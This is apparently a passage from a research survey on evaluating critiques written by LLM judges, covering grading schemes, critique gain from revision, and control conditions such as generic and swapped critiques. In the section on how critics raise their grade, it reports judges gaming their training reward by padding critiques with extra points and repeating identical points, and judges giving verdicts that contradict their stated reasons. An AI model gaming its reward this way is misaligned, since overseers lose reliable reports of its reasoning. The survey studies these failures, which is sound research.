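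These are good reasons to grade critiques during training, but they don't show that the critiques became more faithful. A judge that learns to look for the errors experts cite will probably give better verdicts and write better critiques, whether or not the critiques describe how it reached the verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, even though it wrote the reasons first, so a high grade for the critique evidently doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on it.

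### Grading without a reference critique

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, treat a critique as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be enough to establish the verdict. Their method, DeCert, needs no reference critique. The judge compares two answers on criteria such as correctness and clarity, states its observations, names a winner on each criterion and then gives an overall verdict. Other models produce three scores:

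- Soundness measures whether the observations are true and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
- Coverage measures whether the critique addresses the important differences between the answers. A model that has not seen the critique lists up to six of these, weighted by importance.
- Decision support measures whether the critique's verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict, even if every criterion it leaves open goes the other way.

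The weights for code questions are 40% for correctness, 25% for following instructions, 20% for completeness and 15% for clarity. Suppose a critique shows that answer A is better on correctness and instructions but leaves the other two criteria open. In the worst case for A, B is better on both of those, and A's margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Rescaling from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] gives a decision support score of 0.65. If the judge had chosen B on the same critique, the worst-case margin would be −1 and the score 0. The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the grade zero.

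The researchers tested the scores by damaging 2,000 judgements in known ways. When they reversed the verdict and left the critique alone, decision support dropped in 95.5% of cases, but soundness dropped in only 1.0%. Soundness detected 90.5% of invented observations, while coverage detected only 64.1% of deletions of key points that supported the verdict. The overall grade also dropped in about a fifth of cases when the researchers added true but irrelevant details.

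Coverage is probably the least reliable of the three. GPT-4o mini, the model that listed the important differences, found only 29% of those that human annotators had listed on 500 examples. A critique could therefore lose marks for raising a real issue that the model's list omitted.

A critique can also get a perfect decision support score despite making a factual error. One question asked how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gave about 6.62 hours, and answer B gave about five minutes. One critique preferred A but called B's five minutes "factually correct", and said that A was better because it used the standard rounded speed of light. Its decision support was 1.0 because the winners it named on each criterion favoured A. Its soundness score did reflect the error, at 0.23, and its overall grade was 0.49. A critique that identified B's mistake got 0.98.

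To train judges, Sun, Bai and colleagues collected eight judgements of each example and taught the judge to prefer the best to the worst. They always ranked a right verdict above a wrong one, so when all eight verdicts were right, the ranking depended only on the critiques' grades. On one benchmark, a Llama judge trained this way was 67.0% accurate, up from 63.3% when trained on verdicts alone, and a Qwen judge was 76.2% accurate, up from 73.5%. Before training, 21.5% of the points in the critiques were conclusions that didn't follow from what the critique had said, and training reduced this to 3.3%.

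In one test that went beyond grading the text, Sun, Bai and colleagues edited an answer to change an important fact about it, then checked whether the critique changed too. Before training, the Llama judge updated its assessment of that fact in 64.5% of cases and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0%. After training, the figures were 88.9% and 11.1%. The critiques had become more responsive to the evidence, but the test didn't show that the judge based its verdict on that evidence. The researchers say their analyses do not establish that the critiques faithfully reflect the model's decision process.

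### How critics raise the grade without better reasons

A judge rewarded for its critique may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. Wang, Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall, the share of the experts' points that the critique covered. The judge learned to list far too many points. Its reward rose, but it did worse on benchmarks. In the Minecraft example, a critique with 30 complaints could cover all four points in the reference and get a recall of 1, even if the other 26 complaints were nonsense.

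The researchers then used F1, which should penalise the extra points through precision. But late in a long training run, the judge began to repeat identical points. Its critiques became very long and their grades rose, while its verdicts got worse. A critique with one good point and two bad ones has a precision of 1/3, but repeating the good point seven more times raises this to 8/10 if the grader counts each copy. Wang, Wang and colleagues then instructed the grader to check for repetition first.

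The one-to-one pairing in rationale consistency also keeps a judge from earning credit for repetition, because each expert reason can match only one of the judge's, but it doesn't stop the judge from listing more points. Wang, Liu and colleagues limited the list to a fixed length when they tested judges but not when they trained them, and average precision doesn't penalize bad reasons at the end of the list. In the earlier example, adding ten more irrelevant reasons at the end would leave the reward at 0.42, and one lucky match among them would raise it.

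Padding makes critiques less faithful even when every added point is correct. If the judge reacted to one flaw but learns to list six because experts might mention them, readers can no longer tell which one it reacted to.

### Choosing reasons from a fixed list

An experimenter can avoid some grading errors by having the judge pick its reason from a list, so that a simple program can score it. Shah and colleagues did this in their test with outdated internet standards, where each objection had to name a document and give one reason, such as "replaced", "not yet published" or "content error".

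Scoring by reason changed the results considerably. In the pilot, when Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the citation but not the text of the standards, it objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard. None of those objections said the standard was out of date, so they weren't mistakes about what was being tested.

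A fixed list of options can also prevent a judge from reporting what it detected. Given the incomplete record, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed almost every outdated citation without comment. Shah and colleagues then added an option to say that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini chose it in 14 of 24 cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Without that option, it could have looked as if both judges had missed the conflict.

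### What the text cannot show

A judge that always rejects the longer answer can cite a factual error in that answer, and so write exactly the same critique as a judge that rejected it because of the error. The grader receives identical text in both cases, so it has no basis for giving them different grades, even if it is a stronger model or has a better reference critique.

Graders can still detect some unfaithful critiques, those that contradict their verdicts. If a critique finds A worse on every criterion but the judge chooses A, the stated reasons can't be the whole explanation. The experiment with reversed verdicts shows that graders can find such contradictions when they are blatant.

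A contradiction between the critique and the verdict can have other causes. A judge that is almost evenly split between two answers may pick one by chance, so the experimenter should sample several verdicts or read the probability of each. The judge may also have weighed the flaws differently than the grader expected. It can list three small flaws and still reasonably call an answer good, unless the instructions say how much each flaw should count. If the contradiction persists after these checks, the critique has probably left out or misstated something that mattered. An experimenter can also compare judges by counting contradictions across many judgements, or hide the verdict and test whether the grader can predict it from the critique.

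The absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence. A judge that writes its verdict first can produce a critique to match, and one that chooses the shorter answer can look for a real flaw in the longer one. Once a judge has been rewarded in training for critiques that support its verdicts, it will contradict itself less often whether or not its critiques have become more faithful, so a low rate of contradictions is no longer informative.

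## Revising the answer with the critique and measuring the change

In one common test, a grader only reads the critique. In the other, a reviser uses the critique to revise the answer, and researchers measure whether the answer improves. If the questions have known correct answers, nobody has to judge the critique itself. This second test measures how useful the critique is, but not whether it reflects the model's actual reasons for its answer.

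### The procedure

The experimenter chooses questions with known correct answers, has the model answer each one once, and keeps those answers fixed for the whole experiment. If each condition started from new answers, part of any difference between conditions would come from luck in the first attempts. The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. The critic writes a critique of each answer without seeing the correct one.
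2. The reviser reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes a new answer.
3. The same reviser also writes a new answer from the question and the old answer alone. This is direct revision.
4. A scorer that doesn't know which revision is which compares both with the correct answer.
5. The experimenter compares the two revisions problem by problem.

Critique gain is the quality of the revisions made with the critique minus the quality of the direct revisions. Quality is usually the share of correct answers. On tasks without a single correct answer, it can be a rating or a preference, and it is then more important that the scorer doesn't know which revisions used the critique.

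A model may improve an answer when someone asks it to try again, so the test also needs direct revisions, which the model makes without a critique. Suppose 50 of 100 first answers are right, 57 are right after direct revision, and 59 are right after revision with a critique. Accuracy rises by nine points with the critique, but it rises by seven without one, so the critique gain is two points.

Totals also don't show how often the two conditions differ. A result of 59 to 57 could mean that the critique helped on two problems and hurt on none, or that it helped on 20 and hurt on 18. The usual statistical test, McNemar's test, ignores problems on which both conditions succeed or both fail. It calculates the probability that the remaining problems would split at least as unevenly if each were a coin flip.

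The experimenter must also decide which answers to revise. Requiring the reviser to change every answer can spoil good ones, so some experimenters revise only the answers the critic rejects. The critic's verdict then helps even if its critique is worthless, because the reviser gets a second attempt mainly where the first one failed. To measure the critique's own contribution, the experimenter has to compare these revisions with revisions of the same rejected answers made without the critique.

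### Choosing the reviser

If the critic is also the reviser, it may notice the flaw without the critique, so even an excellent critique can produce a gain near zero. A different model may lack the critic's knowledge and depend more on the critique, but may also misunderstand it. A much stronger model may correct the answer whatever the critique contains.

A human reviser is slower and more expensive than a model, and an expert may not need the critique either. But if people also revise better with the critique, the improvement probably comes from its meaning rather than from some feature of its wording that affects only models. The gain therefore depends on both the critic and the reviser, and changing the reviser may give a different result from the same critiques.

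### Experiments from 2022 and 2023

Saunders and colleagues had their models revise summaries both with and without critiques. The models could keep the original if they gave the revision a worse critiqueability score. Revisions made with critiques appeared to be better than those made without, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Smaller models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision.

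Choosing the best of several critiques takes more computation than writing one direct revision. When the researchers had the model write eight direct revisions of the same answer and keep the best, the results were possibly better than with critiques. The apparent gain from critiques may therefore have come from the extra attempts and the selection.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model replied to requests designed to provoke harmful answers, criticised its own reply and then revised it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model's critique is that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its revised reply advises against it.

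The researchers also had models revise their answers without writing a critique first. They scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness with a preference model, which predicts the replies that people would prefer. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, although the graph shows a very slight advantage throughout. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally more harmless than its first replies. One likely reason is that the revision request already included an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal, so the model hardly needed a critique.

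The researchers kept the critiques anyway, partly because the critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Critiques can do that only if they reflect the model's actual reasons, which this comparison did not test.

In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, one model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. With models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this raised scores by 5 to 40 percentage points over answers written in a single attempt. The increase includes any improvement the models would have made by revising without a critique, so it doesn't measure the effect of the critiques alone. Li (2026) notes in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that other researchers had found by 2024 that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning errors without outside information.

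### Scoring a critique by the correction

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed judging a critique only by the correction that follows it. They objected that an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. When people checked critiques from CriticBench, about a third of those with right verdicts were of low quality.

In RealCritic, the model receives a question and an answer, and writes a critique and a corrected answer. Each corrected answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and the final score is the average over all questions. The benchmark has 2,093 questions from eight sets, mostly in mathematics and science. For self-critique, the model corrects its own first answers. For cross-critique, it corrects answers the researchers collected from other models, about half of which are right.

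| Model in Tang, Li and colleagues | Own first answers | After self-critique | Other models' answers after cross-critique (about 50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

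Five of the six models made their own answers worse. Much of the drop in accuracy came from two sets of science questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Math's accuracy on one of them fell from 86.3% to 50.7%, while its average loss on the other seven sets was less than one point.

The exception was o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Its largest gain was on college mathematics, where its score rose from 20.1% to 44.1%. The other models' first answers scored 40–46% on that set, so o1-mini's low first score may be due to incomplete or badly formatted answers as well as mistakes in reasoning.

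The cross-critique results look better, with gains of 5.1 to 15.6 points over the starting level of 50%. But four of the six models got more questions right when they answered without seeing another model's answer, so a model could get a high cross-critique score by ignoring the other model's answer and solving the problem from scratch.

Tang, Li and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. But the same model still wrote the critique and the correction in one reply, and the researchers did not include direct revision. The scores therefore measure how well a model corrects answers, but not how much its critiques contributed.

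### Using the revision as a training reward

Two groups trained critics by rewarding critiques that led to better revisions. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their method RCO, for refinement-oriented critique optimization. Its reward is critique utility, the probability that a judge prefers a revision made with the critique to the original answer. The researchers estimated it from M revisions:

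CU(c) = (1/M) × [PS(y₁, y₀) + … + PS(y_M, y₀)]

Here c is the critique, y₀ is the original answer, and y₁ to y_M are the revisions. The preference score PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The model that wrote the original answer made five revisions for each critique, and the judge compared each one with the original twice, once in each order. If the judge preferred the revision in six of the ten comparisons, preferred the original in two and called two ties, the utility would be 0.7.

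Training makes useful critiques more likely. The ideal trained critic writes critique c with probability

p*(c) = p(c) × exp(CU(c)/β) / Z

where p(c) is its probability before training, β controls how strongly utility counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a critique with a utility of 0.9 becomes about 2.2 times as likely relative to one with a utility of 0.5, because exp(0.4/0.5) ≈ 2.2. The researchers estimated Z from four critiques of each answer and trained the critic to bring its probabilities close to this target.

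Critique utility compares the revision with the original answer, so it doesn't measure critique gain either. But Yu and colleagues also had the models revise their own answers without a critique, and these revisions scored 72.6 out of 100 on the same measure. Subtracting that score from the critique utility gives the critique gain.

| Critic in Yu and colleagues | Utility before training | Utility after training | Critique gain before | Critique gain after |
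|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 70.8 | 81.1 | −1.8 | +8.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 73.5 | 81.9 | +0.9 | +9.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8 | 84.3 | +3.2 | +11.7 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 78.8 | −2.9 | +6.2 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 78.8 | −9.0 | +6.2 |

Before training, three of the five critics produced worse results than direct revision, which uses no critique. This is easy to miss when revised answers are compared only with first answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 42.1% of first answers were correct. Critiques from the untrained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat raised this to 48.9%, but direct revision raised it to 54.4%. After training, the critic raised it to 64.3%, about ten points above direct revision.

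These results are good evidence that the critiques were useful, but many were not self-critiques, because each critic commented on answers from five different models. Revisions also improved with larger revising models, and the researchers suggest that stronger models interpret critiques better.

Yu and colleagues also found that people's preferences between critiques poorly predicted their preferences between the resulting revisions. Evaluators compared the RCO critic, a trained LLaMA-3-8B, with the same model trained on preferences between critiques and with the larger LLaMA-3-70B. When they judged the critiques, the RCO critic won more often than it lost by 8.5 percentage points against the preference-trained model and 50.5 points against LLaMA-3-70B. When they judged the revisions, the margins were almost equal, at 20.5 and 19.5 points.

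In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic on about 10,000 examples from a larger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025, a high school mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critics often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and their suggestions were too vague to follow.

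The researchers then used reinforcement learning with the reward R = R_j + λR_r, where λ is the weight on the revision reward. The verdict reward R_j is 1 if the critic correctly calls the answer right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. The revision reward R_r applies only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer, and equals the share of revisions that are right. For example, with λ = 1 and eight revisions, a critique that rejects a wrong answer and leads to three right revisions earns 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. If none of the revisions are right, it earns 1. A critique that accepts the wrong answer earns 0.

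After training, revision raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 14.4% to 21.2% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 49.1% to 56.3% for a version of the model trained to reason at length. A Qwen critic trained for the same amount with the verdict reward alone reached 19.6%, so rewarding revisions added only 1.6 points.

Better verdicts can raise accuracy without better critiques, because the reviser rewrites only the answers that the critic rejects. If the critic rejected exactly the wrong answers and one in ten second attempts succeeded regardless of the critique, accuracy would rise from 14.4% to about 23.0%. Tang, Xiang and colleagues did not make direct revisions of the rejected answers, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the critiques.

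Failing to subtract the success rate of direct revision is less of a problem for training than for evaluation. In training, subtracting it would lower the reward equally for every critique that correctly rejects a given answer, so their ranking would not change. An evaluation that doesn't subtract it credits the critiques with corrections the reviser would have made anyway.

### Repairs and damage in a small experiment

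In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer accepted each solution or rejected it with a critique. Gemini revised each rejected solution once, and a program checked the final number.

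| Outcome in Tanveer | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews | Llama-3.1-8B reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Repaired: wrong to right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong and unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Damaged: right to wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answers at the end | 58 | 64 | 52 |

The final number of correct answers is the original number, plus the wrong answers that revision corrected, minus the correct answers it made wrong. Self-review gives 52 + 9 − 3 = 58, and review by gpt-oss-20b gives 52 + 12 − 0 = 64. Answers that were wrong both before and after revision don't affect the total.

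McNemar's test checks whether these changes could be due to chance. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, all 12 problems whose outcome changed went from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 12 would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With self-review, nine outcomes improved and three got worse. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the six-point improvement is weak evidence that self-review helps. The six-point difference between the two reviewers could also be due to chance (p = 0.238).

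Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers. When revising, it kept the correct answer in 15 of these cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. In one of the three, Gemini's critique used the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of a triangle, to argue that the number should be smaller. Gemini followed this critique and changed the correct answer, 17, to 7.

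Self-review therefore did little damage mainly because Gemini ignored bad critiques when revising. If it had followed all 18 bad critiques and each answer had become wrong, as the first three did, the final total would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43. Following every critique would also have meant changing the nine wrong answers that Gemini left alone. At the success rate of its other changes, this would have corrected two or three more answers, and the total would still have been below 52.

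To stay within a usage limit, Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were still unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. Tanveer also compared review with no review rather than with direct revision, so neither the six points nor the 12 measures what the critique added. Gemini might have fixed some of those answers if asked to check them without a critique.

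### Detection, uptake and repair

Final accuracy combines three rates that can be calculated from Tanveer's counts. Detection is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. Uptake is the share of critiques that lead the reviser to change the answer. Repair is the share of changed wrong answers that become right. Correct answers need their own rates because the critic can reject them and the reviser can make them wrong.

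| Rate calculated from Tanveer's counts | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Uptake for wrong answers | 32 of 41 (78%) | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| Repair | 9 of 32 (28%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| False rejection of right answers | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Uptake for right answers | 3 of 18 (17%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The number of repairs is the number of wrong answers multiplied by the rates of detection, uptake and repair. For self-review, this is 48 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 0.28, or about nine. Gemini detected more errors than gpt-oss-20b but repaired fewer of them. Its critiques may have been less helpful, or it may have rejected more of the difficult answers that no critique would have helped fix. The difference in repair rates is also small enough to be due to chance.

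Gemini changed 78% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 17% of the right answers it had rejected. It evidently either recognized many of the bad critiques or solved the problems again and reached the same correct answers. In both cases, the reviser's ability kept the damage low, and the same critiques would have looked much worse with a more obedient reviser.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that the rate at which models change their answers varies far more than the rate at which those changes fail. The study covered models revising their own answers and models debating each other, in 14 combinations of model, method and test set. In debates, models changed between 1.3% and 21.0% of answers. Across all 14 combinations, 53–94% of the changed answers were wrong. The paper calls a changed answer a "detection", so a model that notices an error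 but keeps its answer counts as not having detected it.

They conclude that more rounds of revision cannot improve expected accuracy while most changed answers are wrong. That doesn't follow, because changing one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. Accuracy rises if revision corrects more answers than it spoils. In Tanveer's experiment, half of the answers that changed after gpt-oss-20b's critiques were still wrong, and accuracy rose by 12 points. In one of the debates that Nilayam and colleagues studied, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They suggest that majority voting among the debaters may explain this.

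Nilayam and colleagues' self-correction results also show why damage to right answers should be counted separately. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers, and 34.1% of the changed answers were right. It therefore repaired about 7.4% of all answers, but its accuracy fell by two points, so about 9.4% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong or become unreadable. Nilayam and colleagues describe such damage as rare and group it with failed repairs, which hides the reason for the fall.

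The share of its own errors that a model recognises can differ from the share it corrects. Li gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. One prompt asked the model to judge whether the solution was correct, and another asked it to check the solution and correct any errors. The second prompt is close to direct revision, because the model did not write a separate critique first. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Claude must have fixed many errors that it had not reported, perhaps by solving the problem again. Without direct revisions for comparison, a researcher could wrongly attribute such corrections to a critique.

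Li also asked the models to revise after telling them which step they had identified as the error, a minimal critique that locates a flaw without explaining it. GPT-3.5 then corrected 15.5% of its errors, a critique gain of −11.3 points, and Claude corrected 12.8%, a gain of −16.3 points. The third model, DeepSeek-Chat, went from five corrections to eight, but it had made only 30 errors. The hints may have been wrong and directed the models to sound steps. Li tested only wrong answers, so the results don't show how many right answers the hints would have made wrong.

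How a critique reaches the reviser can matter as much as its content. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two ways of organising a team of models on 4,181 mathematics problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one, a reviewer passed its critique on as advice that the next stage could ignore. In the other, the models shared their critiques with the whole group and had to approve an answer together. The separate reviewer's warnings were right 86.1% of the time, against 64.4% for the group's, but its correct critiques were much less likely to change the answer. The team with the separate reviewer solved fewer problems, so a test based only on final answers would have ranked the less accurate critiques higher.

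## Comparison conditions that show whether the critique's content mattered

Critique gain excludes improvements the reviser could have made without a critique, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the critique's content. A critique tells the reviser that the answer is wrong, may also state the right answer, and takes extra computation to write. Each of these can raise accuracy even if the flaw the critique describes doesn't exist. To separate these effects, an experimenter gives the same reviser the same answers and changes only what accompanies them.

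| Condition | What the reviser gets besides the question and answer | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | Nothing | A second attempt was enough |
| Bare error signal | "This answer is wrong" | Knowing that there was an error was enough |
| Generic critique | One general text, the same for every answer | A reminder to check the work was enough |
| Swapped critique | A critique of an answer to another problem | Any specific-sounding text would have worked |
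| Stripped critique | The answer's own critique, minus any stated solution | The critic solved the problem and the reviser copied the result |
| Equal computation | No critique, but as much computation as the critique took | More computation was enough |
| Hidden authorship | The answer's own critique, with no hint of who wrote the answer | The reviser reacted to the author |
| Known-correct critique | A critique that the experimenter knows to be right | The reviser can't use even a good critique |

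In a test of self-critiques, a comparison condition that tells the reviser only that an answer is wrong should use the critic's own verdict. If the experimenter uses the correct answers to decide which answers to call wrong, the reviser receives information that the critic didn't have.

### An invented example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and then revises its answers under several conditions.

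| Condition | Correct answers | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 50% | |
| Direct revision | 56% | +6 |
| Generic critique | 57% | +1 |
| Swapped critique | 57% | 0 |
| Own critique | 58% | +1 |

An experimenter who measured only the conditions in the first and last rows would credit the critiques with eight points. Six of those points come from the second attempt, one from a general reminder to look for errors, and only one from what the critique says about the particular answer.

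Even that one-point difference is uncertain. Suppose the original critique and the swapped critique lead to different outcomes on 50 of the 1,000 problems, with the original succeeding on 30 and the swapped one on 20. For McNemar's test, z = (30 − 20) / √(30 + 20), or about 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, so the content may have contributed nothing, or more than twice the observed difference. If the true difference is one point and the outcomes still differ on 5% of problems, the experimenter needs about 4,000 problems for an 80% chance of a significant result.

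### Generic and swapped critiques

Many experiments use direct revision as their only comparison. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, used separate models to write an answer, critique it and revise it, and changed the size of one model at a time. Even with the smallest critic, Qwen3-0.6B, average scores were 3.7 to 11.1 points higher than with direct revision, depending on the task. The researchers conclude that the improvement can't come only from additional computation. But they didn't give direct revision the computation that the critic used or try a generic critique, so some of the gain may come from a reminder to look for errors.

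In one example, a model plans meetings with two people. The plan gives Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75 and schedules Nancy's meeting before she is available. The smallest critic identified only the problem with Ronald's meeting, while the largest identified both. A reviser given the generic advice "check the meeting times" might have fixed both problems.

Yang and colleagues also found that the critic's size made little difference. With Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters as critics, the best and worst scores on a task differed by at most 9 points, while changing the reviser's size made a difference of up to 50 points. When the researchers read a sample of the critiques, they found that the large critic's were often not much better than the small critic's. On logic puzzles, 70% of the large critic's critiques were free of misleading advice, against 64% of the small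 critic's. The small effect of critic size therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the revisers hardly used the critiques' content.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a more complete design for writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revises the same first drafts under four conditions: no critique, a generic critique, a critique written for a different draft, and the critique written for that draft. The last two conditions use the same set of critiques, assigned to different drafts, so they have exactly the same mix of lengths, styles and complaints and differ only in whether each critique matches its draft.

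A swapped critique can still be a poor comparison. If the reviser disregards the critique because it is about another problem, the condition is no different from direct revision. If the reviser follows it, it may spoil a good answer, which makes the model's own critique look more valuable than it is. The generic critique helps detect this because it makes no false claims about the answer.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a critique's content can affect training. The researchers trained a small model to produce improved answers after reading its own first answers and a larger model's critiques of them. At test time, the small model answered new questions without any critique. In one comparison, they trained it on about 10,000 problems, changed only the text of the critiques, and repeated each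 condition three times.

| Critique in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own critique | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Generic critique | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

On AMC23, a set of competition problems, own critiques beat swapped ones by 13.4 points but beat generic text by only 5.0. Most of the 13.4-point gap therefore arose because the swapped critiques did harm. Using only the swapped condition would have more than doubled the estimated value of the critiques' content.

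Training on each answer's own critique gave the best results on all three tests, which is reasonable evidence that the critiques' content mattered. But the advantage over generic text was only two of the 40 problems on AMC23 and about one of the 30 on AIME24. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it was 1.5 points. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also compared training with and without critiques and report a relative difference of up to 114% on AMC23, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the critiques' content from the effect of their presence. The experiment is also weak evidence about self-critiques, since a larger model wrote the critiques and they affected the small model only through training.

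Experimenters can also test whether a critique's content has an effect before any revision takes place. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) has a model reread a flawed solution with a critique in its prompt and measures how much the critique changes the probabilities the model assigns to the solution's words. It then subtracts the change produced by a critique of a different solution. If the content matters, the remaining change should be largest at the sentences that contain errors. Olmo-3-32B's critiques of its own solutions passed this test on all three tasks, and the 7B version's passed on two. But the 32B model's critiques made it favour a correction on only one task, so a self-critique can direct a model to the right sentence without helping the model correct it.

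### Telling the reviser only that the answer is wrong

A critique usually implies that the answer is wrong, and this alone can be useful. Tao, Friedland and colleagues measured how useful it is in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), using 709 four-option mathematics questions. After a model answered, they told it only whether it was right or wrong and let it answer again.

The five models corrected between 16.8% and 41.3% of their wrong answers. A model that ruled out its original answer and guessed among the other three options would correct 33.3%. DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) did better than guessing, GPT-4o did about the same, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected about half as many as guessing would.

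The signal still raised every model's accuracy, by 1.1 to 7.4 points over revision without it, partly because the models kept at least 97% of the answers the researchers had confirmed as right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 80.1% before revision, 79.1% after revision without the signal, and 86.5% after revision with it. If an experimenter supplies critiques only for wrong answers, the revising model could gain in the same way from seeing which answers have a critique, without reading the critiques.

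Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps it more when there are fewer options. On a yes-or-no question, it reveals the correct answer, so a critique of a wrong answer can't add any information about which answer is correct.

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) tried to separate the error signal from the critique's content. They used questions about cause and effect in which mistaking a correlation for a cause leads to the wrong answer. Their critiques point out flaws in the model's reasoning, such as ignoring a third factor that could influence both the supposed cause and its effect. They returned each model's wrong answers with one of three messages and counted the corrections.

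| Message | GPT-4 Turbo (782 wrong answers) | GPT-5.2 (369 wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Critique of the causal reasoning | 58.7% | 69.9% |
| Text of equal length and similar framing, without causal terms | 52.8% | 74.5% |
| A request to reconsider, such as "Are you sure?" | 5.2% | 52.6% |

With GPT-4 Turbo, the causal critique raised the correction rate 53.5 points above that of the bare request, and the text without causal terms raised it 47.6 points. The 5.9-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006). With GPT-5.2, the text without causal terms did slightly better than the critique, though the difference could be due to chance. Chang and Geng conclude that causal content matters for GPT-4 Turbo, while any structured critique is enough for GPT-5.2.

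These tests used only wrong answers, so a message that persuaded a model to change every answer would look effective. Chang and Geng therefore also checked how often models abandoned right answers. Models did this in 10–31% of cases when the message included a statement that the answer was incorrect, but never in about 300 tests when the message contained only the critique. Without the statement, GPT-4 Turbo still corrected 55.9% of its wrong answers, compared with 34.5% when the critique also lacked causal terms. This is better evidence that the content mattered, because the models changed wrong answers and kept right ones without being told which were which.

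### Critiques that give away the solution

A critic may solve the problem and put the solution in its critique. If the critique ends with "the answer should be 42", the reviser can copy the number and ignore the rest. The improvement in the answer then measures how well the critic solves problems, and would be the same even if the flaws it listed were imaginary.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), another training study, includes comparisons designed to detect this. The full feedback lists errors and ends with the correct answer. One version omits the answer, along with any listed error whose description reveals it, unless the answer already appeared in the student model's solution. Another keeps only the answer. A third replaces all the feedback with a generic message: "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo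 it."

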